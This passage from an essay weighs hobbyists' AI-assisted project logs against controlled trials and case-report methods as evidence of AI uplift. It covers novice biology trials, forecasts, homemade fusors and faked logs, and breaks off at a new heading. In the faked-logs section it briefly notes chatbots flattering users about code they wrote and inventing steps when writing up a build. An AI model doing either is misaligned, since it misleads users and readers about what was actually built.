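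The biology trial excluded the most skilled users because it admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Active Site's estimate that AI multiplied success by between 0.69 and 2.4 is therefore for "the average novice". Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though he expects them to be substantially harder because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

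METR's software data provide some evidence for the second premise. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates speedups of between 5% and 25% in different contexts, compared with 6% overall, so the average does seem to hide some variation. The author also calculates a combined speedup of 20%, but deliberately uses values that favor high speedups and does not offer the result as a best guess. Still, many builders claim that they could not have done the project at all without AI, which is a much larger effect than finishing a task somewhat faster.

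The argument also assumes that capable people gain more from AI, not just that they achieve more. A talented builder may have a high Y₁ and an equally high Y₀, and the log records only Y₁. In Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task, better nonverbal reasoning predicted success about as strongly with AI (odds ratio 1.84) as without it (1.95), so AI did not visibly widen the gap between stronger and weaker participants. Prior experience of biology or of AI did not clearly change the effect either. But these were exploratory comparisons on one task, among people who were all close to being beginners, so it remains unknown whether AI adds more for someone like Nazoordeen or Conyngham than for the average novice.

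## The case for trusting controlled trials instead

In the 153-person trial, four of the novices with AI completed all three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks, as did five of the novices with only the internet. Any of the four could have posted an impressive project log about a beginner succeeding at difficult biology with a chatbot. A reader who saw those four logs but never heard about the other five people would probably have credited the AI.

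The main reason to trust trials over logs is that a success story shows only the outcome with AI, and collecting more stories doesn't reveal the outcome without it. People who take this view can add that when researchers measured both in a laboratory, the difference was too small to detect reliably.

Researchers who argue for trials have mostly compared them with benchmarks, not with hobbyists' accounts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, call such trials a "gold standard" for measuring causal effects. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the 153-person trial and another study from the same month as "the most rigorous attempts yet" to assess AI's biological risks empirically. Righetti is more guarded, and writes in the METR post that trial results may be "first among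 equals" but need careful interpretation. If trials are worth running when the alternative is a benchmark, the case for them is stronger when the alternative is a hobbyist's project log, which lacks a benchmark's fixed questions and score.

Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, and it still appears to be the most recent to put novices in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, relies on it for evidence about physical lab work. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

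### How the trial worked

The three core tasks represent stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the organisers used low-risk materials. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, so many were new to lab work but not to biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each task had a goal but no instructions, and staff gave no technical guidance. Participants could try as often as they liked.

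Before the work started, the team publicly registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Registration makes it harder for researchers to measure many things and then feature whichever result favours their theory. The team also took steps to keep the assessors from knowing who had AI. Participants used pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", two coordinators who did no scoring collected the samples, and the assessors received samples from both groups mixed together. An assessor who expects AI to help might otherwise be lenient with a borderline result, and hobbyists have no such safeguard when they judge whether their own machines work.

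The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block some risky requests, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the result. The comparison group also had a lot of help, including search engines, textbooks and video. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had some small flaws. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, although excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The team relaxed the success criterion for one core task after the study had ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, which would presumably welcome a finding of low risk. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on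 the design but had no authority over it.

### What the trial found

The table gives the share of each group that completed each task. Active Site rounds the figures for individual tasks other than cell culture.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core task: cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
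| Core task: final stage | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Extra task: a laboratory measurement | 10% | 7% |

The risk ratio for the main outcome is 0.79, so the AI group's success rate was about a fifth lower. That estimate is very imprecise because only nine people finished in total. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

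Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, is more informative because many more people succeeded at it. The AI group was 13.5 percentage points ahead (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about 6% of the time, just above the 5% threshold researchers usually use. The test was one-sided, meaning it looked only for a benefit; a test that also allowed for harm would have given a P value roughly twice as high. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, the chance of at least one P value this low could be as high as 22%.

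Other results make a real benefit in cell culture more likely. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). But this comparison excludes people who stopped coming, so if AI affected who stayed, the two groups may no longer be alike.

Suppose the gap in cell culture is real and AI made nobody worse off. Then 55 of every 100 people in the AI group would have succeeded without AI, and another 13 or 14 succeeded because of it. So about four in five of the successful AI users didn't need it. In general, the share of AI-assisted successes that depended on AI is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. For cell culture the ratio is 1.25, so the share is 20%.

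Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. If 10 of 100 novices would succeed at such a task with the internet, the best guess is that about 14 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range of 7 to 26.

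By the same rule, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that about 30% of AI-assisted successes depended on the AI. The share would be 62% at the top of the range, with no net benefit at the bottom. These figures are a useful starting point for reading a novice's log about a similar task, but only if the person who posted it resembles the trial's participants.

The model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model adjusts it using the AI group's better results on other tasks. That is reasonable if the tasks have something in common, but the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

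The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. These leads aren't independent evidence, because a group that leads at one step tends to start the next with more people. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started and get further. A hobbyist could easily see that help as the reason a project worked.

### How much nine successes can settle

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a success rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would mean about 17%.

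"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect. The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect on the average novice, and many builders claim a very large effect. Someone who writes that they could never have done a project without AI is claiming an effect larger than a ratio of 2.62. They may be right about themselves, but if the same were true of most novices, the trial's results would have been very different.

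The other obvious limitation is the age of the models. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. A log posted in late 2026 describes work with much better models, so the ratio of 1.42 may be too low for it. A comparison group is still necessary, because a better model raises Y₁ but the log still contains no measurement of Y₀.

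Both of the published hands-on trials also tested biology, while most project logs describe electronics and other hardware. A bad solder joint shows up within minutes and is easy to redo, whereas a failed cell culture may take days to show. Fast feedback might make a chatbot's suggestions more useful, because the builder can try several in an evening, but it might help people who have only a search engine just as much. Without a trial of hardware projects, it is hard to say how far the biology results apply to them.

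### What informed people expected

Parry and colleagues, writing for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

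The trial's low power doesn't explain why the result fell so far below the 27% forecast. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, and it is very unlikely that only four did by chance. The forecasters had some reason to predict a high rate, since OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. They seem to have expected more of that knowledge to carry over to lab work.

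| Forecasters | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they expected the work to be much easier for novices than it was. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the model's estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. The superforecasters judged the difficulty far better but expected AI to double the success rate. These differences are noisy because each group was so small, and Parry and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions from them. Even so, the forecasts contain two separate errors, one about how hard the work is and one about how much AI helps.

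Anyone who reads a log and thinks "a beginner could never have done that alone" is forecasting how novices perform without AI, usually with less information than the virologists had. Readers can't simply correct for the errors in such forecasts, because they don't run in one consistent direction. The forecasters overestimated how well novices without AI would do on the whole sequence, but Hong and colleagues found that such novices did much better than expected at cell culture, which many specialists had thought people learn from a mentor.

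Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. This may be an overcorrection. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term, and a single trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence for slow progress until 2030.

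### The Los Alamos pilot

The ten-person study at Los Alamos National Laboratory looks more favourable to AI. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues recorded where people failed. On the first day, all five people with AI and four of the five without it succeeded. On the second day, three of the five with AI and one of the remaining four without it succeeded, and everyone who reached the third day finished. Most of the gap therefore comes from one day's work by nine people.

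Random assignment could easily have produced this difference. If the same four people would have succeeded whatever they used, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four of five. The paper reports a total of three of five for the other group, but it also reports one success on each attempt, which adds up to two.

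The comparison is also weaker because experts stepped in when participants got stuck, so the group without AI had a human adviser when a chatbot might have helped most. Romero-Severson and colleagues judged the procedure too easy to be a good test because people without AI could mostly complete it, though they add that the experts' help makes this uncertain.

The pilot's observations are more interesting than its totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later model avoided this, but users found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. A builder might leave such an episode out of a log or tell it as a joke, and a success rate would not show it either.

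Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer description to statistical significance because they think people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. Supporters of trials could reply that random assignment is meant to deal with such differences, provided the groups are large enough. But large groups are expensive. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and still had too few successes to settle the main question.

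### Larger effects at the computer

Some trials do find large effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the 153-person trial with the study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices gained a great deal from AI, and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar split among professional scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab. So someone who trusts trials should be fairly ready to believe a log that credits AI with help on data analysis, but slower to credit AI with the hands-on part of a project.

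Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that beginners who had a chatbot managed difficult laboratory work. This evidence is harder to interpret because, like a project log, it gives only Y₁, the outcome with AI. More than half of the internet-only novices in the 153-person trial succeeded at cell culture, so the success of novices with AI needs to be compared with the success rate of novices without it.

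### The precedent of amateur biology

Amateur projects served as evidence in a similar argument well before chatbots. In the 2000s, supporters of synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer, predicted that the work would soon need little skill. In 2008, Markus Schmidt described a world where "practically anybody with an average IQ" could create new organisms in a home garage. Two groups came to represent this change: do-it-yourself biologists, who work at home or in community laboratories, and the student teams in iGEM, an international competition to design and build biological systems.

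*Synthetic biology and biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) argued that this picture was misleading. The three social scientists at King's College London drew on years of observation at scientific and policy meetings, other researchers' fieldwork, a review of documents, a workshop for 23 specialists and historical cases of bioterrorism. They also used work by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, whose study of the American and Soviet weapons programmes found that intangible barriers such as tacit knowledge mattered a great deal.

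Senior academics guided the student teams, and students already trained in biology usually did the central laboratory work. One student had hoped to get laboratory experience but gave up after a few weeks because the project was too short for them to learn the basics. An ethnographer who followed two teams saw experiments fail repeatedly, partly because standard biological components did not work reliably.

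Among do-it-yourself biologists, trained scientists tended to do the more sophisticated experiments, while amateurs struggled with simpler tasks. A group in Manchester that had built its own laboratory machine found that the hardest part was pipetting samples into place, and experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn. DIYbio.org had more than 2,000 members worldwide, but far fewer regularly did experiments.

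Much of this applies to the AI projects. Nazoordeen had help from dozens of advisers and Conyngham from two research centres, much as student teams have help from academics, and a headline about a garage or a bedroom makes that help easy to overlook. In both periods, commentators also took a few visible projects as a sign of what anybody could do.

Synthetic biologists promised better components and cheaper materials, which did little for a beginner who couldn't use a pipette. The parallel with chatbots is weaker here because a chatbot offers advice during the work, which is closer to what the student teams got from their supervisors. If it can do some of a supervisor's job, the old objection is less convincing.

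In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also cite iGEM, now with 7,500 students a year, and teenagers who do biology at home to show that people can learn basic laboratory skills fairly quickly. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, and that diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. The Manchester group's experience fits that estimate. Jefferson and colleagues treated those weeks as a notable obstacle, but Jia and colleagues regard them as a short delay. The 153-person trial gives Jia and colleagues some support, since 78% of the internet-only group passed the liquid-handling warm-up. If beginners can learn such skills without AI, a log that shows a beginner using them is weaker evidence of uplift.

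Jefferson and colleagues had no comparison group either. They formed their conclusions in private meetings, most of which they could not quote, and then chose many of their published quotations to illustrate those conclusions. Their most persuasive evidence came from researchers who had spent months with particular teams and recorded who did the laboratory work, who helped and how often the experiments failed.

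## The case for treating logs as case reports and checking them

A researcher who had followed Nazoordeen for the whole month could report what Claude told him, what his friends told him and whose advice he took. Very few hobbyists have such an observer, so people who take the third view of project logs would try to recover this information afterwards and judge how likely it is that AI made the difference. This can show how the AI helped and where it went wrong, and it may suggest a question worth testing in a trial, but it won't measure the size of an effect.

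### How medicine uses single cases

Doctors have a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. The drug may not be the cause, and nobody can observe the same patient over the same weeks without it. Doctors report such cases anyway, because clinical trials can't reveal every harm.

In its 2005 guidance, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises drug companies to look in these reports for "safety signals", meaning concerns that an illness is more common among a drug's users than expected. A signal usually calls for more investigation, which may or may not show that the drug caused the illness. A single well-documented report can be enough for a signal, particularly if the illness returned when the patient took the drug again, or if it hardly ever occurs without the drug. The Uppsala Monitoring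 Centre (UMC), which analyses drug-safety reports, is a little stricter and typically needs more than one report, according to its *Clinical assessment*.

Project logs usually report successes rather than harms, but the point about rarity still applies. If beginners almost never build a certain machine, a well-documented case of one who built it with AI deserves a closer look. It is hard to know how rare such successes are, though. Even the virologists misjudged this in the forecasts for the 153-person trial.

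FDA wants a report to describe the illness and list everything else the patient was taking or had recently stopped taking, including over-the-counter medicines and dietary supplements. It should also cover the patient's earlier health, how the doctors reached their diagnosis, and test results from before, during and after treatment. In a project log, the equivalent of other medicines would be forum threads, videos, friends and experts. The equivalent of a recently stopped drug might be the gathering where Nazoordeen helped build A-frame houses.

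Journals have a similar standard in *The CARE guidelines* (2013), which came out of a concern that case reports written without a standard weren't rigorous enough to guide treatment or study design. Its 13-item checklist includes a timeline, the other diagnoses the doctors considered, and the patient's perspective and consent. A timeline alone would improve most project logs by showing the preparation that a claim such as "built in two days" leaves out.

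FDA considers it rarely possible, even with a complete report, to be very sure that a drug caused one person's illness. Reviewers have used the labels "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and FDA asks anyone who uses such labels to explain their reasoning. Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that anecdotes usually need formal verification, but some don't. Among project logs, the closest to an exception may be one where the device's code matches the code in the builder's chat transcript line for line. That would be very good evidence that the AI wrote the code, though the builder might still have found similar code elsewhere.

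Researchers who review many case reports often score them with eight questions that Murad and colleagues devised. According to *The Methodological Quality of Case Series Published Early vs. Late*, over a thousand systematic reviews have used this tool. *Dengue and Acute Pancreatitis*, a 2025 review, lists the questions, which cover how the author selected the case, whether the author properly established the exposure and the outcome and ruled out other causes, and whether the follow-up was long enough. Two reviewers score each report separately and discuss any disagreements.

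These questions could be applied to logs with little change. Nazoordeen's first fusor would do well on outcome, because a journalist saw it produce plasma. It would do badly on exposure, because the published accounts contain only fragments of what Claude told him, and on other causes, because dozens of people were also advising him.

FDA warns that its database of drug reactions can't be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs, because many reactions go unreported, some appear twice, and publicity affects how many people report. Rosie's vaccine is likewise one case, even though it has appeared in more than half a dozen articles. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* also notes that common products may have more reports because more people use them. Similarly, more AI-assisted builds in 2026 than in 2024 could mean only that more builders use AI.

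FDA analysts can draw hypotheses from reports without a denominator. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention, say, liver failure with the same share for all drugs. The method could also be used on project logs, though this is only a suggestion. Suppose 6% of the AI-assisted logs on a website describe custom circuit boards, compared with 2% of all its logs. The ratio of three would suggest circuit boards as a subject for a trial. It would not show that AI helps people make them, because people who like chatbots may also like circuit boards.

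### A weather station as a case report

A beginner builds a garden weather station that sends its readings to a phone, but the station keeps restarting. After two weeks of guesswork, the beginner describes the fault to a chatbot. The chatbot suggests that the power dips whenever the radio transmits, and recommends a part to steady the supply. An hour later, the station has stopped restarting.

The table applies FDA's main signs of causation to this invented case.

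| Sign in a drug report | Equivalent for the weather station |
|---|---|
| The illness began when one would expect | The fault lasted two weeks and stopped within an hour of the advice |
| The patient had no symptoms before taking the drug | The builder had not already suspected the power supply |
| The drug is known to have such effects | The advice is sound electronics and matches the change the builder made |
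| Nothing else explains the illness | The builder didn't also change the battery or ask a friend that evening |
| The illness stops without the drug and returns with it | The restarts return when the builder takes the part out, and stop when it goes back in |

The last test is easy to do on a weather station, and it would show that the advice was right, but not that the builder needed a chatbot to get it. A search engine might have produced the same answer in ten minutes. Taking the part out also doesn't make the builder forget what the chatbot said, whereas most drugs eventually leave the body after a patient stops taking them.

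To find out, the builder would have to tackle some later problems without the AI. Suppose that 20 new faults appear over a year, and the builder randomly assigns ten to the chatbot and ten to a search engine, allowing one evening for each fault. If the builder fixes nine with the chatbot and five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the chatbot's favour about 7% of the time. METR's software trials used this design with more than one person. The result would apply only to this builder's faults, and lessons from one fault would carry over to the next. For hobby hardware, the design is only a suggestion, and it would require patience from the builder.

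### Levels of verification

All of this assumes that the device works. Evidence for that ranges from the builder's word to a second working copy. A fusor illustrates the differences well because its most important product, neutrons, is invisible.

| Evidence | What it can show about a fusor | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The builder believes it made neutrons | Honest mistake or exaggeration |
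| Photograph | Something glowed | A glow is not fusion, and AI can generate the picture |
| Video | The machine ran while the gauges moved | Editing; neutrons don't show up |
| Measurements with raw data | A detector counted more with the machine on than off | Heat or electrical noise can produce false counts |
| Inspection by a knowledgeable visitor | A second detector agrees | It covers one day's run |
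| Independent replication | Someone else got the same result from the same design | The second builder may be far more skilled |

The order isn't strict. Careful measurements with raw data are worth more than a visit from someone who can't interpret the machine, and Ashlee Vance could not have detected neutrons when he visited the first fusor. An engineer who replicates a fusor shows that the design is sound, but to support the claim about AI, another beginner would have to succeed with the same chatbot. If researchers added beginners without the chatbot, they would be running a trial.

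Experts inspected Aidan McMillan's fusor. He wanted a place in Guinness World Records as the youngest person to achieve fusion, which, Gibson reports, required two specialist witnesses. Robert Dwyer of Los Alamos was one, and he recruited the other, Carl Willis, who had helped Dwyer build his own fusor. Because Willis brought his own detector, the result didn't depend on McMillan's instruments. Willis estimated that the fusor produced at most perhaps 220,000 neutrons a second, and said it was nowhere near a record for output or efficiency. The two men checked that McMillan understood the safety precautions, and Dwyer looked for poor insulation and exposed wires.

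Willis's visit couldn't settle when McMillan first made neutrons, because the reading shows only what the machine did that day. Gibson writes that McMillan reached his goal by the age of 11, and that the check took place the day before he turned 13. But the article also puts the first neutrons four years after he began at the age of eight, which would make him about 12. The reading also can't show who designed the machine, since it would have been the same if McMillan had relied on a chatbot throughout. A similar visit could settle whether Nazoordeen's second fusor made neutrons, but not what Claude contributed.

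The rules at Fusor.net create some record of how builders made their machines. Hull expects applicants to the Plasma Club to have posted about the assembly over time and to appear in a photograph with the machine and its instruments. In 2020 he removed all the club's existing members and required anyone who wanted to rejoin to show that they met the new criteria. He also created a higher tier in the Neutron Club for people who use their neutrons to make another material radioactive. This is a stronger test because the material stays radioactive for a while after the fusor is off, so it can be measured without electrical noise from the machine. However, Hull accepts builders who had money, equipment or professional guidance from others, so membership is evidence that a machine works but not much evidence of what its builder could have done alone.

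A Neutron Club application from November 2017 shows how much experienced readers can find in a few photographs. A high-school student posted pictures, readings from two kinds of detector and a summary of about a year's work. Hull replied that the first detector seemed to be old or affected by heat, and that any neutrons in the second detector's count would be buried in electrical noise. Another member recognised the second detector in the background of a picture and saw that it had far too little surrounding material. The student answered that the seller must have been mistaken about how much it needed. He also posted earlier pictures of the first detector with matching serial numbers and a calibration certificate.

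One member thought that fusion was possible with his equipment but that he was unlikely to have detected it. Members wanted evidence that he had the right fuel, and pictures of the same detector before and after a run. They did not accuse him of faking anything, and several offered to help. In another applicant's thread, a member warned that a thin project history hurts a claim and that the board was "very hesitant" to admit people quickly. That applicant later made Hull's list.

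An applicant today could ask a chatbot to draft answers to questions about theory, so it is more useful to request new evidence, such as a photograph of the detector in a different place.

### Faked and AI-written logs

The website Hackaday has covered hobbyists' projects for 22 years. In an August 2026 editorial about AI, its editors wrote that they were seeing more projects with circuits that make no sense and claims that defy physics, which they compared to the perpetual motion machines of the past. They have never trusted a hardware project that consists only of computer renderings, and they now consider a project with only AI-generated images "a huge red flag".

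Hackaday's editors consider it "not really relevant" whether someone consulted friends or a chatbot, provided there is something special in the project. That is sensible for a magazine, but it means an article may not mention whether the maker used a chatbot, which is the fact that matters most to an uplift researcher.

Some readers complained in the comments that the site's vetting was already poor. One argued that when people wrote projects that were mainly code themselves, a working project was evidence that they were competent, so it probably did what they said it did. But someone who doesn't understand the code may believe a chatbot's flattering description of it and post a false log without lying. A chatbot that writes up a real build from rough notes could also fill the gaps with steps that never happened.

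Websites that host designs for 3D printing have had to make formal rules to deal with AI-generated models. Fabbaloo's *Makerworld Introduces New Image Requirement to Address Misleading AI-Generated Model Listings* (2026) describes how some uploaders generated an attractive picture with AI, used a second tool to turn it into a 3D model, and posted the model under the original picture even when the two didn't match. Since 5 February 2026, MakerWorld, which belongs to the printer company Bambu Lab, has required at least one photograph of a real print that matches the file. Printables, another such site, makes users tag AI-generated models. Kerry Stevenson, who wrote the article, prefers MakerWorld's rule because people who download a model mostly care whether it looks like its picture.

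Both rules are useful for evidence of uplift because the photograph supports the result and the tag records that AI was involved. On MakerWorld, Bambu Lab also asks creators to label models that are mostly or entirely AI-generated, and its software adds the label when it detects such a model.

Other communities have disclosure rules but no test of the finished object. EngineerZone's *AI-Generated Content Disclosure Required* makes members of Analog Devices' electronics forum tick a box when a question or discussion contains AI-generated material. LoveCrafts' *Disclosure of AI Use (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) covers craft patterns, including their charts and photographs. These labels don't show whether a chatbot tidied the grammar or designed the circuit. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* describes a more precise method, in which contributors must add an "Assisted-by"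 tag to any contribution made with AI. A hobbyist could tag each entry in a build diary in the same way.

### Getting better records

The easiest improvement would be for builders to announce a project before they start. A dated post could give the goal, what would count as success, the builder's relevant experience, and which AI and other help they expected to use. There would then be a record of abandoned projects, and builders couldn't leave out relevant experience, such as earlier work on greenhouses, after a project had succeeded. Builders could still post the announcement after finishing, so a few photographs of the unassembled parts would help.

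Trials already use advance registration. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the work began, and in the METR post Righetti calls the forecasts people registered in advance "a very useful reference point". Fusor.net's progress posts partly serve the same purpose for hobbyists, because they show a project before anyone knows how it will end. A public register of AI-assisted builds has been suggested but does not yet exist.

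Full transcripts would show what the AI advised, and a notebook would show what the builder then did. Rodriguez and colleagues used this combination in the laboratory to correct the trial's original scoring. It takes a lot of reading, and Righetti lists how to find a model's wrong advice in hundreds of pages as an unsolved problem. An AI model could make the first pass, but it might share the errors of the model that gave the advice, so someone would have to check a sample by hand.

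Failures need their own reporting format. FDA asks people reporting medication errors to describe the products involved, the sequence of events, the setting, the kinds of staff involved and anything that contributed. A builder could report bad AI advice in a similar way, by giving the question, the answer, what happened next and how long it took to notice the problem. Langenkamp's article about his failed genome sequencing shows that some people will publish a failure unprompted. A forum section for AI-assisted failures would be easy to set up, though this idea is also untried.

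### What checking costs

Checks take up honest builders' time. In *Question / feedback about the new photo check on older models*, a thread on Bambu Lab's forum, a designer complained that MakerWorld had automatically hidden one of their models, even though its page already had a photograph of the printed object and two videos. The designer had to supply another photograph and another video to restore it. They had made some of their other models for other people and no longer owned a copy to photograph.

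MakerWorld had given owners of existing models 90 days to comply, but that doesn't help someone whose genuine photograph fails an automatic check. Bambu Lab's *Model not appearing on MW and Photo Requirement Gone?* explains that the company switched from having creators tick a box to analysing every image automatically. Another user in the complaint thread pointed out that cheats now generate pictures with layer lines, the fine ridges that 3D printing leaves. A stricter check would catch more of these pictures but would probably also reject more real ones.

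Expert visits are much more expensive, and few people can do what Willis did. The FDA recommends the most aggressive follow-up for serious reactions that nobody knew a drug could cause. By the same logic, researchers would spend little time checking a log of another weather station and a lot checking one that reports a beginner's success at something that usually takes years of training.

Those are also the cases where full records are most sensitive. Transcripts can reveal a builder's health, address or finances. The blogger who sequenced a genome at the kitchen table was investigating a family illness, so complete data would expose relatives too. Nazoordeen's Claude project contained e-mails and transcripts of calls with other hobbyists, and his consent to publish would not cover them. Many fusor builders are still at school, so a rule that asks for their photograph raises privacy concerns.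 Medicine deals with this by asking for the patient's consent, but anyone collecting logs would need consent from several people.

Detailed logs can also be dangerous. One of the eight questions for scoring case reports is whether the description would let another investigator replicate the work. That much detail is useful in a log about a weather station, but for a project that could hurt other people, it would amount to a set of instructions. A builder could instead show the records privately to a qualified reviewer, who would publish only the outcome, the AI's role and a label such as "probable" or "possible". Readers would have to trust the reviewer, and for hobby projects this too is only a proposal. Some risk would also remain, because private records can leak and a reviewer who wanted to see the result again would be asking someone to repeat the dangerous part.

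## Whether the project would have succeeded without AI

In June 2010, more than a decade before capable chatbots existed, Mark Suppes achieved fusion in a homemade device. He was the 38th private individual to do so, according to MPR News' *Do-it-yourself reactor*. Suppes was a web designer in Brooklyn. He had no background in nuclear physics and had never studied electrical engineering (Boing Boing, 2012). If he had posted the same project in 2025 and thanked a chatbot, many readers would have taken it as a clear case of uplift.

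For some kinds of project, the record of similar people who tried before AI gives at least a rough idea of whether a builder would have succeeded without it. People who count builds as evidence assume that most of the builders would have failed without AI, and people who trust trials object that a log can't show this.

### Fusor builders before chatbots

To use that record, a researcher has to decide what counts as success, find similar builders who attempted the same project without AI, and work out what share of them succeeded. The definition of success matters a great deal for fusors, because producing a glow is much easier than producing neutrons.

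Most beginners can probably produce a glowing plasma in a fusor if someone teaches them. MIT's *IAP fusor workshop inaugurates Nuclear Maker Space* describes a six-hour course in January 2020 in which students and staff, working in pairs, built 14 fusors. Every pair produced a plasma, though the voltage was too low for fusion. One first-year student had never used much of the equipment. The participants had a good deal of help, since the university's machine shop had already made the base with its pump and gas connections, and instructors showed people how to use the tools.

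The workshop is therefore a reasonable comparison for Nazoordeen's first fusor, which also only glowed. He had to find his own parts, but he had four weeks and dozens of advisers. It seems quite likely that he could have produced plasma without Claude.

Fusion itself is much harder, but by early 2024 Hull's list of amateurs who have proved they achieved it had nearly 100 people and teams. Thiago Olson, a 17-year-old in Michigan, built his fusor over two years, according to ITER's *High school student achieves fusion in basement*. Suppes also took about two years, and Gawker's *the gucci employee who built a nuclear reactor in brooklyn* puts the cost at about $39,000. Jackson Oswalt of Memphis started at 11 and succeeded hours before his 13th birthday in 2018, according to Guinness World Records' *Youngest person to achieve nuclear fusion (male)*.

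The closest match to Nazoordeen may be Jamie Edwards, a 13-year-old in Preston, England. World Nuclear News' *British boy builds fusion reactor* reports that Edwards started in November 2013 with a £2,000 ($3,300) grant and a little-used laboratory from his school, and claimed fusion the following March. Nazoordeen claimed fusion about six months after starting his first fusor, and said his second cost $3,000. If both claims are right, Edwards roughly matched Nazoordeen's speed and budget a decade earlier. But Edwards didn't join Hull's list until June 2015, so he may have needed another 15 months to get convincing evidence.

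These cases show that untrained people can build a working fusor without AI, but not that Nazoordeen could have, because most people who tried and failed before AI left no record. In a forum thread called *wasted potential*, Hull estimates that 99% of the people who turn up at Fusor.net "never do much of anything" and says that those who reach plasma rarely go on to fusion. These very rough figures put a random newcomer's chance of making neutrons well under 1%.

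But Nazoordeen bought the parts, sought out experts and kept going until the machine glowed, so he wasn't a random newcomer. The right comparison is with people who got that far without AI. Their success rate must have been higher than 1%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Uncertainty about the success rate before AI also makes the upper limit on AI's contribution uncertain. Suppose 40% of equally committed builders achieved fusion before AI. Even if all such builders now succeed, at most 60% of the successes depended on AI. If the earlier rate was 1%, the limit is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. The historical record is therefore most useful for showing that AI was often unnecessary, and it can show this only for projects at which similar builders often succeeded before AI.

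News coverage is a poor guide to how often that happened. ANS's *Teenager's school project achieves plasma* (2024) covers Cesare Mencarini, a 17-year-old in Cambridge, England, whose fusor glowed in the same summer as Nazoordeen's. The article repeats a belief that his was the first nuclear reactor built in a school, although Edwards had used a school laboratory ten years before. Early counts of successful amateurs also conflict. Schechner (2008), in *Nuclear Ambitions*, reported that 42 people had qualified for the Neutron Club, yet Suppes was supposedly only the 38th nearly two years later. Perhaps one count included every member of a team and the other counted each team as one builder.

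### Comparing the numbers before and after AI

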